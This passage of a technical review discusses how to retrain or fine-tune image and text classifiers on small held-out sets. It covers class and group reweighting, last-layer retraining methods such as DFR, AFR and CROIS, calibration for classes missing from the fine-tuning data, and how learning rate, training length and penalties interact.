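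In theory, weighting all the data also works better than discarding examples from the common class. In the same case, with the class averages four standard deviations apart, the error on each class is about 5.5% with the best weight and 9.1% after cutting the common class down to the size of the rare one. That cut discards 60% of the data and raises the ratio of features to examples from 0.2 to 0.5. Kirichenko and colleagues found that balanced subsets of CelebA worked much better than repeated draws from the small groups, which seems to conflict with the theory. But the two versions they compared also differed in other ways, and the last layer had many more features than there were blond men.

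Stromberg and colleagues review earlier work on layers that have more features than examples and can fit every label. That work found that, with common losses and long enough training, weighting the examples changes how quickly training reaches the final classifier but not the classifier itself. On Waterbirds, AFR fits 2,048 features to 959 examples, so its weights may work only because the penalty or early stopping prevents a perfect fit.

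To apply their formula to real networks, Stromberg and colleagues replace d with an effective dimension, which is the number of directions that account for 99% of the variance in the features. The effective dimension was only 3 for a CelebA task and 2 for a task with aeroplanes and trucks. In the CelebA task, the network had to recognise straight hair, which 21% of the faces have. With 20 examples from this task, the formula gives a weight of about 5.3, compared with 3.8 for inverse frequency, and the larger weight gave a much lower error on the worse class. With 1,000 examples, the two weights are nearly the same, and neither was the best in practice.

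The 99% threshold is a rule of thumb, and a different one could change δ considerably. The theory covers weights for whole classes, so it applies to AFR's β but doesn't give a value for γ. Its practical lesson for small held-out sets is to try weights above the inverse-frequency value, and to collect more examples of the rare class if the classifier still does worse on it with very large weights.

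### Fine-tuning on generated failures

A held-out set contains only the errors that happen to be in it. Slack, Rauschmayr and Kenthapadi (2021), in *Defuse*, generate new ones for image classifiers with a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses each image into a short code and can turn a code back into an image. Their method works in these steps:

1. Encode each training image, change its code slightly and decode the result.
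2. Keep the new images whose original label differs from the classifier's prediction.
3. Cluster the codes of these images, so that each cluster holds failures of a similar kind, such as thin 6s that the classifier takes for 1s.
4. Show people ten images from each cluster. If most of their labels disagree with the classifier, treat the cluster as a failure region and give all its images the majority label.
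5. Draw 256 images from each region for fine-tuning and another 256 for testing.

The fine-tuning loss is L(D) + λ · L(F), where D is the original training data and F is the set of generated failures. A change that corrects the failures but worsens performance on the original task raises L(D), so keeping D has the same purpose as keeping the correctly classified examples in Just Train Twice. Slack and colleagues try a range of values for λ and select the model by accuracy on ordinary images.

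| Dataset | Regions | Test set before | Test set after | Failure regions before | Failure regions after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 19 | 98.3% | 99.1% | 29.1% | 96.4% |
| Street-view house numbers | 6 | 93.2% | 92.8% | 31.2% | 99.9% |
| German traffic signs | 8 | 98.7% | 97.7% | 27.8% | 85.6% |

Fine-tuning on the generated errors without clustering them raised accuracy on the failure regions to only 58.3% for MNIST and 65.4% for house numbers. This comparison favours Defuse because its fine-tuning images come from the same clusters as the failure-region test images. Slack and colleagues also kept the variation within each cluster very small for house numbers and traffic signs, so the 99.9% partly measures performance on near-copies of the fine-tuning images.

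The ordinary test sets are better evidence of whether the corrections are worthwhile. Accuracy on them rose for MNIST, perhaps partly because of the additional training, and fell for the other two datasets. For traffic signs, the one-point drop means about 63 more errors on 6,315 test images. Some of the corrected failures were serious, such as 50 km/h signs that the classifier read as 80 km/h, but the paper doesn't measure how often such images occur on real roads.

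Generated images in the failure regions are also harder to label. On house numbers, an average of 66.6% of annotators chose the majority label for these images, compared with 83.2% for other generated images. One wrong decision about a region would give all 256 of its fine-tuning images the same wrong label.

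## Which examples to label, and how many

Reweighting changes how much each held-out example counts but doesn't add labelled examples, so the composition of the held-out set limits what any of these methods can correct.

The easiest source of labeled examples is a random part of the training data, set aside before the original training. These examples already have labels, and the network has not been fitted to them, so its mistakes on them show how it performs on unseen source data. But the held-out set has the same mix of groups as the rest of the source data, and if the source has no blurred images, the held-out set has none either. Reweighting the held-out examples can correct an imbalance between classes or groups, but not a change in the inputs, such as blur.

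A group-balanced sample can correct reliance on a spurious feature, but someone has to identify the feature and find enough examples of the rare feature-label combinations. The label may still be correlated with other features.

A fresh random sample from the target reflects whatever has changed, including changes that nobody expected, but it may contain too few examples of rare groups. If the target resembles CelebA, where 0.9% of the faces are blond men, a random sample of 300 faces will include about three blond men on average, with a 6% chance of none. A reasonable compromise is to label a random target sample first and then search for more examples of any group that is nearly absent.

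### Why imbalanced held-out data seemed to help

LaBonte and colleagues used standard training on most of the training data, then retrained the last layer on the remaining, randomly chosen part. They reported that this could do substantially better on the worst group than standard training on all the data. They called this a "free lunch" because the held-out part had the same small share of worst-group examples as the rest. In December 2025, Hill and colleagues tested and rejected one explanation for this result and argued for another.

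The explanation they rejected starts with neural collapse, the tendency for the features of all training examples in a class to move toward the class average late in training. Most waterbirds in the training data are on water, so the average would mainly describe a waterbird on water, and a last layer fitted to these averages would rely on the background. The features of held-out images would not collapse, because the network never fitted those images. Training the last layer on them with gradient descent would then tend toward the maximum-margin classifier, whose boundary is as far as possible from the nearest example. Earlier theory links that classifier to good worst-group accuracy under certain conditions.

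Hill and colleagues measured collapse with

NC₁ = (1/K) · tr(W B†)

where K is the number of classes, W is the covariance of the features around their own class averages, B is the covariance of the class averages and B† is its pseudo-inverse. NC₁ is zero when every example sits exactly at its class average. On all four benchmarks, it fell in the first few epochs and then levelled off. It had not approached zero even after more than three times the usual number of training steps, and it stayed within a factor of ten of its value on held-out data.

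This test may have measured the features before they were averaged for the last layer. The paper gives the feature dimension of a ResNet-50 as 100,352, which is 2,048 × 49, but the last layer receives only 2,048 numbers, each an average over 49 positions in the image. Before averaging, two waterbirds in different corners of the picture have very different features, which raises W, so the averaged features could have collapsed further than NC₁ suggests.

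The evidence against the margin half of the explanation is stronger. Even after ten times the usual number of steps, the retrained layer had not converged to the maximum-margin classifier, so ordinary retraining stops well before reaching it. Hill and colleagues also found little correlation between a group's smallest margin and its test accuracy, with coefficients from −0.14 to 0.53. This second result is weaker evidence because they ran only three seeds and did not divide the margin by the norm of the weights, so doubling every weight would double the margin without changing any prediction.

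Their preferred explanation is that last-layer retraining helps when the held-out set has better group balance than the training set. To test this, they removed examples until the minority groups were 5%, 10%, 20%, 50% or 100% as large as the majority groups. They varied this ratio separately in the training and held-out data and kept the total amount of data in each stage constant. They also trained the standard comparison models on the held-out examples, so both approaches used the same number of images.

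Retraining gave significant gains only when the held-out ratio was higher than the training ratio, and hurt performance when it was lower. A last layer retrained at a given ratio scored about as well as a whole network trained at that ratio, most clearly on CivilComments. MultiNLI was a partial exception, because its worst-group accuracy fell as the groups approached equal size. Swin-Tiny, a vision transformer, showed the same pattern as the ResNet on Waterbirds and CelebA.

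The correlation between the two kinds of model averaged above 0.9 on Waterbirds and CivilComments, but each coefficient comes from only five pairs of results. On CelebA, the five coefficients range from 0.35 to 0.93. The accuracies are better evidence than the correlations.

Hill and colleagues then used the benchmarks with their natural mix of groups. Without class balancing in either stage, retraining the last layer on a random split of the training data lowered worst-group accuracy or left it within one standard deviation of standard training on all four benchmarks.

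### How two earlier methods balance the groups

LaBonte and colleagues balanced the classes in the original training as well as in retraining. In the original training, they did so by drawing the rarer class more often. Hill and colleagues found that this damages whole networks on CelebA and CivilComments, so retraining had an unusually weak model to improve on. Even so, if the original training used a poor balancing method, retraining the last layer on class-balanced held-out data can recover the worst-group accuracy of a model trained with a good one, without retraining the whole network.

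Automatic feature reweighting (AFR) also balances the groups indirectly, as seen in its weights on Waterbirds. At γ = 0, AFR is the same as class-balanced retraining with upweighting.

Group balance probably isn't the whole explanation, because selective last-layer fine-tuning (SELF) did well on CelebA even though its chosen examples included very few blond men. Hill and colleagues accept that the particular examples chosen may matter in some cases. SELF also slightly exceeded deep feature reweighting (DFR) on Waterbirds and MultiNLI, although they suggest DFR is a likely upper limit for methods without group labels.

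Waterbirds needs separate treatment because it is the only one of the four benchmarks whose held-out data have a different distribution from the training data. The table shows what happens to each validation set when both classes get half of the total weight:

| Group | Share of validation set | Share after class balancing |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 38.9% | 25.0% |
| Landbird on water | 38.9% | 25.0% |
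| Waterbird on land | 11.1% | 25.0% |
| Waterbird on water | 11.1% | 25.0% |
| Woman, not blond | 43.0% | 25.4% |
| Man, not blond | 41.7% | 24.6% |
| Blond woman | 14.5% | 47.0% |
| Blond man | 0.9% | 3.0% |

In experiments by LaBonte and colleagues, class-balanced retraining matched DFR on Waterbirds because balancing the classes there also balances the groups almost exactly. On CelebA, where class balancing leaves blond men with 3% of the weight, class-balanced retraining scored 13 points lower than DFR.

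A method fitted to the Waterbirds validation images without group labels still benefits from the group information used to build the set, so its score does not indicate how well it would do with an ordinary random sample. Hill and colleagues avoid this problem by setting aside 20% of the training images instead, as does AFR.

### Subsampling, resampling and upweighting

There are three common ways to balance classes or groups:

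- **Subsampling** cuts every class or group to the size of the smallest, usually once before training.
- **Resampling** keeps all the data but draws a class or group at random first, then an example from it, so rare examples repeat.
- **Upweighting** draws examples at their natural rate and multiplies the loss of the rare ones.

Resampling and upweighting minimise the same loss on average, but their individual training steps differ. CelebA's training set has one blond man per 117 faces. With upweighting, about three-quarters of random batches of 32 contain no blond man, and when one does appear, he gets about 52 times the weight of a face from the largest group, so the steps are erratic. With resampling, a batch contains eight blond men on average, but the same faces recur often and are easy to memorise. Upweighting doesn't make the steps erratic when a solver fits a linear layer using all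 the data at every step.

When Hill and colleagues trained whole networks with either method, worst-group accuracy fell sharply during training on CelebA and CivilComments. Group upweighting also failed on MultiNLI. Subsampling avoided these failures, but it hurt performance on Waterbirds when they balanced only the classes.

The paper attributes the Waterbirds result to the loss of rare examples, but that can't be the full reason. Cutting the 3,682 training landbirds to 1,113, the number of waterbirds, leaves about 56 landbirds on water. Cutting every group to the size of the smallest also leaves 56, and that version worked well with far fewer images. The two versions differ in their proportion of rare examples, which fits the paper's main argument better than the loss of rare examples does.

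A linear last layer is less prone to these failures but can still have them. On CelebA, DFR with subsampling consistently beat DFR with resampling or upweighting, no matter how Hill and colleagues had balanced the original training.

Another option is to let the weights change during fitting. Nguyen, Zhang and Nguyen (2022), in *Improved Group Robustness via Classifier Retraining on Independent Splits*, propose a method called CROIS, which trains the network on one part of the data without group labels, then retrains the last layer on another part with group DRO. Group DRO keeps raising the weight of whichever group currently has the highest loss. They compared it with fixed balancing methods on the same features, using 30% of the training data for the last layer:

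| Last-layer method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upweighting | 87.1% | 85.0% | 67.0% | 56.4% |
| Subsampling | 81.1% | 86.1% | 64.0% | 59.3% |
| Group DRO | 90.2% | 90.4% | 78.0% | 69.1% |

These are worst-group accuracies. Subsampling does worst on Waterbirds because this part of the data has only 18 waterbirds on land, so the balanced subset has just 72 images. On CelebA, which has 423 blond men in this part of the data, it does slightly better than upweighting. Subsampling makes sense when the smallest group is reasonably large. If that group has only a dozen or two examples, upweighting with a penalty or early stopping wastes less data. The comparison probably understates subsampling's potential accuracy, because Nguyen and colleagues mostly used default settings, without DFR's L1 penalty and repeated fits.

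### Equal groups are not always necessary

Pan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization*, ask whether a balanced set is the only good one. They analyse two classes and one spurious feature, with normally distributed features and unlimited data. Let m₁ measure how well the features separate the classes and m₂ how well they separate the backgrounds. The best linear classifier for a given training mix then depends on τ, the weight on the background features relative to the class features, and an intercept b. If b = 0, accuracy is

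Φ((m₁ + τm₂) / √(m₁ + τ²m₂))

for groups whose background agrees with the label, and the same with −τm₂ in the numerator for the others. Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z.

With m₁ = m₂ = 2, groups of equal size give τ = 0 and 92.1% accuracy on every group. A tenth of the mixes that Pan and colleagues sampled averaged at least 91.8% over the four groups, so many unequal mixes do nearly as well as the balanced one.

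Small departures from balance reduce worst-group accuracy more than they reduce the average accuracy that Pan and colleagues use in their theory. At τ = 0.1, the average is 91.8%, only 0.3 points below the best, but accuracy is 93.9% on two of the groups and 89.7% on the other two. Worst-group accuracy has fallen by 2.4 points.

Some unequal mixes do no harm in this model. According to the paper's equations, τ and b are both zero if the classes are equally common and each background has the same share in both classes. For example, 400 labelled birds could include 180 of each kind on water and 20 of each kind on land. The background would then carry no information about the label, so using it would not improve the classifier's predictions. With real data, 20 birds would also have to be enough to represent each group on land.

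Pan and colleagues do not state this rule, but one of their experiments fits it well. They calculate which change in the mix would raise average accuracy fastest, and resample a synthetic version of Waterbirds in that direction instead of toward equal groups:

| Training set | Class A, background 1 | Class A, background 2 | Class B, background 1 | Class B, background 2 | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
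| Original | 1,124 | 28 | 6,404 | 1,444 | 37.6% |
| Examples repeated, equal groups | 6,404 | 6,404 | 6,404 | 6,404 | 36.6% |
| Examples repeated, guided mix | 5,799 | 857 | 6,404 | 811 | 54.1% |
| Examples removed, equal groups | 28 | 28 | 28 | 28 | 83.7% |
| Examples removed, guided mix | 190 | 28 | 209 | 27 | 84.8% |

In both guided mixes, the classes are almost equal in size, and background 1 makes up 87% of class A and 89% of class B. When examples are repeated to reach the guided mix, each of the 28 rare images appears about 31 times, compared with 229 times for equal groups. This may explain much of the guided mix's 17.5-point lead. When Pan and colleagues removed examples instead, the guided mix kept 454 images and equal groups kept 112, but worst-group accuracy was only about one point higher with the guided mix.

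The paper also reports a gain in average accuracy over the groups for that last pair, from 77.7% to 90.1%. The 77.7% figure must be wrong if the worst-group accuracy of 83.7% is right, because the average cannot be below the lowest group accuracy.

The guided direction also worked for deciding what to collect next. Pan and colleagues started from three imbalanced mixes on each of four datasets and added the same number of examples either in the guided direction or toward balance. After 15 steps, the guided mix had higher worst-group accuracy in all 12 comparisons, by 1.4 to 12.2 points. But they chose starting mixes for which the theory predicted a large difference. For many other mixes, the two directions are similar.

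The method also needs estimates of m₁ and m₂, which come from the group accuracies of a model trained on the existing data. The estimates may be inaccurate when there are few labels. A simpler version that uses only the sign of each recommended change was less sensitive to these errors.

Pan and colleagues used the guided mix to retrain the last layer with DFR, SELF, AFR and a fourth method that learns a weight for each example. They kept the number of fitting examples and the rest of each method the same. On Waterbirds and CelebA, DFR and SELF kept their worst-group accuracy, and AFR kept or improved its own. With the methods' usual data, worst-group accuracy on CelebA had been 87.5% for DFR, 82.6% for SELF and 80.7% for AFR. DFR can therefore use fewer minority examples than equal groups would require. The result is less useful for AFR, because building the guided mix requires the group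 labels that AFR is designed to avoid.

### How much a larger held-out set helps

Nguyen and colleagues measured how CROIS does with fewer group-labelled validation examples. The label counts below follow from the sizes of the validation sets and cover both fitting and choosing the settings:

| Share of validation set | Waterbirds labels | Waterbirds worst group | CelebA labels | CelebA worst group |
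|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60 | 87.8% | 993 | 87.3% |
| 10% | 120 | 88.2% | 1,987 | 87.6% |
| 20% | 240 | 90.4% | 3,973 | 89.6% |
| 100% | 1,199 | 90.9% | 19,867 | 88.5% |

Going from 60 to 240 labels on Waterbirds added 2.6 points, and the next 959 labels added only half a point. The full-set results used default settings, while Nguyen and colleagues tuned them for the smaller sets. This may be why 20% of the CelebA labels gave a higher score than the full set.

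The small sets contain very few examples of some groups. Sixty random images from the Waterbirds validation set include about seven waterbirds on land, and 993 from CelebA include about nine blond men. Surprisingly, so few examples are enough for nearly 88% on either dataset, but a different draw could give a different result. The standard deviation over three runs was at most 1.3 points.

CROIS also has to divide the training data between learning features and retraining the last layer. Nguyen and colleagues varied the share p for the last layer. The last row shows what happens if both stages use the same examples:

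| Share for the last layer | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | – | 88.9% | 73.8% | 63.3% |
| 10% | 83.5% | 90.3% | 75.3% | 68.7% |
| 30% | 89.6% | 90.6% | 77.9% | 68.6% |
| 50% | 89.5% | 88.2% | 74.4% | 71.0% |
| No separate split | 75.2% | 69.2% | 67.9% | 67.6% |

A 30% share of the training set is best or nearly best on three datasets. On CivilComments, 50% works best, probably because the smallest groups are so rare that a smaller share contains too few of their comments. On Waterbirds, a 10% share includes only about six waterbirds on land, and 5% gave no usable sample of that group.

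CROIS with p = 30% matched or beat group DRO trained on the whole training set on every dataset except CivilComments. It saves fewer labels than it appears to, because Nguyen and colleagues also used the group labels of the whole validation set to choose the best epoch. For Waterbirds, that adds 1,199 labelled images to the 1,439 used to train the last layer.

The number of minority examples matters more than the total. When Nguyen and colleagues removed examples of the other groups from the data for the last layer, worst-group accuracy hardly changed. They also derive an upper bound on the difference between training and test loss for the worst group, one term of which is

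3(ln 2 + B) · √(ln(2G/δ) / (2n))

where n is the number of examples in the smallest group, G is the number of groups, B limits the length of the last layer's weights and δ is the probability that the bound fails. Halving this term requires four times as many examples from that group, and adding examples from other groups doesn't reduce it. The bound is too loose to say how many labels to collect. With n = 18, G = 4, B = 1 and δ = 0.05, this term alone is about 1.9, while the logistic loss of a coin toss is only 0.69.

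More labels do not necessarily make it safe to update more layers. With the same 30% of the data, applying group DRO to the whole network instead of the last layer lowered worst-group accuracy from 90.2% to 79.8% on Waterbirds and from 90.4% to 78.3% on CelebA. The difference was about three points on MultiNLI and zero on CivilComments.

### Choosing unlabelled examples by clustering

When unlabelled target data are plentiful, the network's features can help decide which of them to label. Yang (2023), in *Last Layer Retraining of Selectively Sampled Wild Data Improves Performance*, found that fitting a new classification layer to a small number of labelled target examples significantly improved accuracy under natural shifts. Yang then studied clustering as a way to choose those examples. The basic procedure has four steps:

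1. Run the unlabelled target examples through the frozen network and save their features.
2. Group examples with similar features into clusters.
3. Choose some examples from every cluster and label them.
4. Fit the new last layer to the labelled examples.

Suppose 5% of the target examples form one of four clusters. Choosing 40 examples to label at random would include about two from that cluster, while choosing ten per cluster would include ten. The second method overrepresents the small cluster, which helps if the cluster corresponds to a group with low accuracy. To estimate average target accuracy from these labels, each of the ten examples should count 0.05/0.25 = 0.2 times as much as in a random sample, and examples from the larger clusters should count more.

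Clustering can separate examples only if their features differ. If the network represents waterbirds on land much like landbirds on land, the two will share a cluster, and a few labels from that cluster could miss the waterbirds. Using more clusters may separate them, but leaves fewer labels for each cluster. SELF uses disagreement between two versions of the model, which can identify such examples even if they don't form a cluster.

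### Classes missing from the held-out set

A few hundred labels may not include every class, and fine-tuning can then make the classifier almost stop predicting the missing ones. Mai, Chowdhury and colleagues examined this problem in *Fine-Tuning is Fine, if Calibrated* (NeurIPS 2024). They took classifiers trained on photographs or other source data, fine-tuned every layer on target images from about half of the classes, and then tested the classifiers on target images from all the classes.

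On ImageNet-S, which contains sketches of 1,000 kinds of object, accuracy on the 500 missing classes fell from 23% to 3%, while accuracy on the other 500 rose by roughly 60 points. The network seems to have kept the features it needed for the missing classes. To check this, Mai and colleagues discarded the last layer, averaged the features of some labelled images from each class and assigned each test image to the class with the nearest average. Accuracy on the missing classes was higher with the fine-tuned features than with the original ones, even though the full classifier had lost 15 to 40 points on them.

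They then restricted the full classifier to choosing among only the missing classes, and it could still tell them apart well. The problem was therefore that the fine-tuned model scored the classes in its fine-tuning data too high relative to the missing classes.

The usual cross-entropy loss makes this likely. For each incorrect class, the derivative of the loss with respect to the class's score is the probability the model gives that class, so gradient descent lowers the score in proportion to that probability. If a class appears in the fine-tuning data, its score is also raised on the examples where it is correct, but a missing class has no such examples.

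The correction adds a constant γ (unrelated to the γ in AFR) to the scores of all the missing classes. Suppose "bicycle" and "truck" are missing classes, and a sketch of a bicycle gets scores of 6 for "dog", 5 for "bicycle" and 3 for "truck". With γ = 2, the "bicycle" score rises to 7 and the sketch is classified correctly. A sketch of a dog with scores of 9 for "dog" and 4 for "bicycle" is still classified correctly, but γ = 6 would raise its "bicycle" score to 10 and cause an error. Adding γ doesn't change how the missing classes rank against each other, so the correction works only if the model can still distinguish them.

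With this correction, ordinary fine-tuning beat a more complicated method designed to preserve the missing classes on many of the benchmarks. The features remained useful across different numbers of fine-tuning classes, across learning rates with stochastic gradient descent, and even when the fine-tuning classes were animals and the missing ones were vehicles. With Adam, the optimiser on which AdamW is based, poorly chosen settings noticeably reduced performance on the missing classes, but smaller learning rates and weight decay prevented this.

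Mai and colleagues offer a partial explanation for why the features can improve. In a gradient descent step, the change in the features of an image from a missing class depends mainly on the fine-tuning images most similar to it. If the network learns from those images how sketches differ from photographs, its features for images from the missing classes improve too.

The correction requires the original last layer, or at least its weights for the missing classes. DFR trains a new last layer from scratch, so it needs labelled examples of every class the model must recognise. A missing group is harder to correct for than a missing class, because the model has no separate score for a group such as waterbirds on land. If every waterbird in the held-out set is on water, adding a constant to the "waterbird" score would also make the model misclassify some landbirds as waterbirds, so the only remedy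 is to find and label some waterbirds on land.

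## Learning rate, training length and regularisation

Once the held-out examples and their weights are chosen, the learning rate, training length and regularisation determine how far training moves the model toward fitting them. Fine-tuning starts from the model's original parameters and moves toward those that best fit the held-out labels. With a few hundred labels, the best-fitting parameters reflect chance features of the sample as well as the real difference between source and target, so stopping partway usually works best.

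The learning rate η, the number of steps T and the strength λ of a penalty for moving away from the original weights have overlapping effects, and a simple loss function is enough to calculate the overlap.

### Why a short run resembles a penalty

Take one direction in the space of weights and suppose that the loss along it is a parabola,

½ · h · (θ − θ*)²

where θ* is the value that fits the held-out labels best and h is the curvature. A direction is steep (large h) if moving along it changes the predictions on many held-out examples, and nearly flat if it hardly affects them. The gradient is h(θ − θ*), so each step multiplies the remaining distance to θ* by 1 − ηh. After T steps, the weights have covered the fraction

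1 − (1 − ηh)^T

of the way from the original value θ₀ to θ*.

Now suppose that training runs to the end, but with ½λ(θ − θ₀)² added to the loss. At the minimum the two pulls cancel, so h(θ − θ*) + λ(θ − θ₀) = 0. Solving for θ gives a covered fraction of

h / (h + λ)

A penalty written without the ½, like the one in the general objective at the start, needs half this λ for the same effect.

When h is small, the first fraction is about ηTh and the second about h/λ. They agree if λ = 1/(ηT). With η = 0.1 and T = 50, the matching penalty is therefore 0.2:

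| Curvature h | Covered after 50 steps | Covered with λ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 0.1 | 0.39 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.83 |

Both methods leave the flat directions almost where they were. This is useful because the held-out labels contain little information about those directions, and a full move to θ* would mostly fit noise. In the steep direction, 50 steps cover more than 99% of the distance to θ*, while the penalty stops 17% short. *Multi-scale Feature Learning Dynamics* (2021) derives the same correspondence by replacing exp(−ηTh) with 1/(1 + ηTh), which is accurate only when ηTh is small. At h = 1 the two expressions are 0.007 and 0.17.

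*A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares* (Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani, 2018) proves that no single λ reproduces early stopping in every direction. The weights after each step of gradient descent exactly solve a penalised problem, but the penalty differs between directions. In the example, 50 steps are equivalent to a penalty of about 0.15 where h = 0.1 and 0.005 where h = 1. *Regularization-wise double descent* (2022) likewise finds that early stopping and the penalty have the same effect only when the penalty strengths or step sizes are adjusted for individual parameters.

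Using early stopping instead of the penalty adds a limited amount of error, at least in linear regression. Ali and colleagues set λ = 1/t, where t stands for ηT with very small steps, and show that the expected squared error in the weights under early stopping is at most 1.69 times that under the penalty at every point in training. If both methods use their best setting and the true weights have no preferred direction, the ratio is between 1 and 1.22.

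Their analysis assumes that training starts from zero weights, whereas fine-tuning starts from trained ones. The equivalence still holds for a single regression if each weight is measured from its starting value. *A Statistical Theory of Regularization-Based Continual Learning* (2024) extends it to a sequence of linear regressions, each starting from the previous one's weights, with a matrix of learning rates instead of a single η.

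Classification is harder because the logistic loss may have no minimiser θ*. If a linear layer can separate the fitting examples perfectly, as it usually can with 2,048 features and 532 images, scaling up the separating weights always lowers the loss, so training never converges to finite weights. Either early stopping or a penalty keeps them finite. *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression* (2025) also connects the early-stopping and penalty paths in this case, but does not establish an exact match. For a deep network, a parabola approximates the loss only locally at best, so 1/(ηT) indicates only the order of magnitude of the equivalent penalty.

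### How far to go with more labels

The error formula of Ali and colleagues also gives the best distance to travel. For one direction, let b be the distance from the starting weight to the true target value, σ² the noise in the labels and u the fraction covered. The expected squared error is

b²(1 − u)² + (σ²/(nh)) · u²

The first term is what the model has not yet learned about the target, and the second is the noise it has picked up from n examples. The sum is smallest at

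u = b² / (b² + σ²/(nh))

When h = 0.1, σ² = 1 and b² = 0.1, the best fraction with 100 labels is 0.5, which takes 69 steps at η = 0.1. With 400 labels, it is 0.8, which takes 160 steps. A penalty of σ²/(nb²) gives the same fractions, so the penalty should be a quarter as large when there are four times as many labels.

At a fixed batch size, quadrupling the number of labels also quadruples the steps per epoch. In this example, keeping the number of epochs constant would raise the steps from 69 to 276, which is too many, but staying at 69 would be too few. As the held-out set grows, the best run therefore has more steps but fewer epochs. Because b and σ² are unknown in practice, the formula can't replace trying several settings.

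### Tuning the rate and the length together

The calculated progress depends almost entirely on the product of the learning rate and the number of steps. In the two steeper directions of the table, 500 steps at 0.01 cover 0.39 and 0.99 of the way, the same as 50 steps at 0.1. A learning-rate sweep with a fixed number of epochs is therefore also a sweep over training length. If a rate of 0.0001 does better than 0.00001 after ten epochs, that may only be because it got ten times as far, and the slower run might have caught up by epoch 100.

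The learning rate and number of epochs should therefore be tuned together. Evaluating the model on the selection part after every epoch of every run, and keeping the best combination of learning rate and epoch, requires no more training than the sweep.

Three common features of training change the effective distance:

- **A falling learning rate.** The sum of the rates over all steps replaces ηT. A cosine schedule, which lowers the rate smoothly to nearly zero, covers about half the distance of a constant rate.
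- **Momentum.** Each gradient keeps contributing to later steps. With the usual setting of 0.9, its total contribution is ten times what it would be in plain gradient descent.
- **Adam.** Because of its scaling, a weight moves by roughly η per step whether its gradient is large or small. A rate of 0.001 for Adam and a rate of 0.001 for stochastic gradient descent (SGD) have little in common.

### Settings in the surgical fine-tuning study

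The appendix of the study by Lee and colleagues gives useful starting points because it covers several kinds of shift. The table below lists their label counts and settings. The last column multiplies labels by epochs to give the maximum number of target images the network could process during fine-tuning, counting repeats.

| Target data | Labels | Epochs | Learning rates tried | Image passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
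| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 15 | 0.001, 0.0001, 0.00001; last layer: 0.1, 0.01, 0.001 | 15,000 |
| CIFAR-10 with renamed labels | Not stated | 15 | The same | – |
| Corrupted ImageNet | 5,000 | 10 | 0.001, 0.0001, 0.00001 | 50,000 |
| Living-17 | 850 | 15 | 0.0005, 0.0001, 0.00001 | 12,750 |
| Entity-30 | 1,500 | 15 | 0.0005, 0.0001, 0.00001 | 22,500 |
| Waterbirds | 400 | 100 | 0.005, 0.001, 0.0005 | 40,000 |
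| CelebA | 400 | 50 | 0.001, 0.0005, 0.0001 | 20,000 |
| Camelyon17 | 100 | 10 | Eight, from 0.00000001 to 0.0001 | 1,000 |
| FMoW | 62 | 10 | Eight, from 0.000001 to 0.25 | 620 |

The first seven rows used Adam, and the last two used SGD with a cosine schedule and batches of 32. At that batch size, ten epochs on FMoW are only about 20 steps, which helps explain why the learning-rate grid goes up to 0.25. When Lee and colleagues repeated the FMoW experiment with AdamW, they searched learning rates no higher than 0.0001.

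The epoch counts are upper limits, since every run kept the weights from the epoch with the best accuracy on held-out target data. That held-out data needs labels in addition to those used for training. For Camelyon17, the settings were chosen using a second set of 100 images. Most runs also used a weight decay of 0.0001, a weak penalty that pulls the weights toward zero.

On the two CIFAR tasks, the learning rates in the grid for the last layer are 100 times higher than those for everything else. The paper doesn't explain this, but one possible reason is Adam's step size. With batches of 100, for example, 15 epochs on 1,000 images are 150 steps, so at a learning rate of 0.001 each weight can move by at most about 0.15. If every layer moves that far, the changes compound through the network and can transform its output, whereas moving only the last layer leaves the features fixed and changes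 the output much less. The renamed labels also require a large change in the last layer, because the weights that used to identify class 0 now have to identify class 9.

In the other experiments, the last layer had the same grid of learning rates as the other parts. On corrupted ImageNet, its learning rate never exceeded 0.001, and a higher rate might have improved its accuracy. A comparison between layers is fair only if each layer's grid includes its best learning rate.

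The learning-rate grids are roughly logarithmic because the distance the weights move is proportional to the learning rate. Going from 0.00001 to 0.00002 doubles that distance, while adding the same 0.00001 to 0.001 increases it by 1%. Three evenly spaced values between 0.00001 and 0.001 would be 0.00001, about 0.0005 and 0.001, which leaves a fifty-fold gap between the first two and makes the last two nearly redundant. A first sweep in factors of ten, followed by values about three times higher and lower than the best one, covers the range with few runs.

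If the best value lies at the edge of the grid, the real optimum may lie outside it. The remedy is to keep adding values in that direction until the best one has worse scores on both sides. If the lowest learning rate scores best, the original model should also be scored without fine-tuning, since lower rates may be scoring better only because they change the model less. Similarly, if the last epoch scores best, training should continue, and if the first does, a lower learning rate will give a finer choice of stopping points.

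### Schedules in more recent studies

In *Evaluating Few-Shot Pill Recognition Under Visual Domain Shift*, Chu, Tarroni and Li (2026) adapted a pill detector to five new classes with one, five or ten labelled examples of each. They used a deliberately simple schedule of 2,000 SGD steps in every run, with momentum of 0.9, a fixed learning rate of 0.001 and no early stopping. They froze the network's main feature extractor to limit overfitting.

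Accuracy in classifying the pills that the detector located levelled off at one example per class, although the detector still missed many overlapping pills. Chu and colleagues fixed the number of training steps so that only the number of labels would vary, but this meant that training used each example ten times as often with 5 labels as with 50. The study shows that this schedule can work with very few labels and a mostly frozen network, but not that it is a good choice, because it didn't compare learning rates.

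In *Medical Image Segmentation*, Kutlusan and Li (2026) adapted the same pretrained network in several ways, training as few as 385 parameters and as many as 22.1 million, and gave each configuration its own learning rate and training budget. They argue that comparing methods at a single setting can make an effect of that setting look like a difference between the methods. Their task was outlining polyps and lesions, but the argument applies equally to comparing last-layer and full fine-tuning.

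### A penalty toward the original weights

Weight decay, the standard penalty in deep learning, pulls the weights toward zero. That makes sense for a network trained from scratch, but in fine-tuning it erases things the model already knows. Li, Grandvalet and Davoine (2018), in *Explicit Inductive Bias for Transfer Learning with Convolutional Networks*, proposed pulling toward the starting point instead and called the method L2-SP. Its penalty is

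(α/2) · ‖w_S − w_S⁰‖² + (β/2) · ‖w_N‖²

where w_S are the weights shared with the original network, w_S⁰ are their original values, and w_N are the weights of any new layer, which have no useful starting point. If the model keeps its old last layer, the second term disappears.

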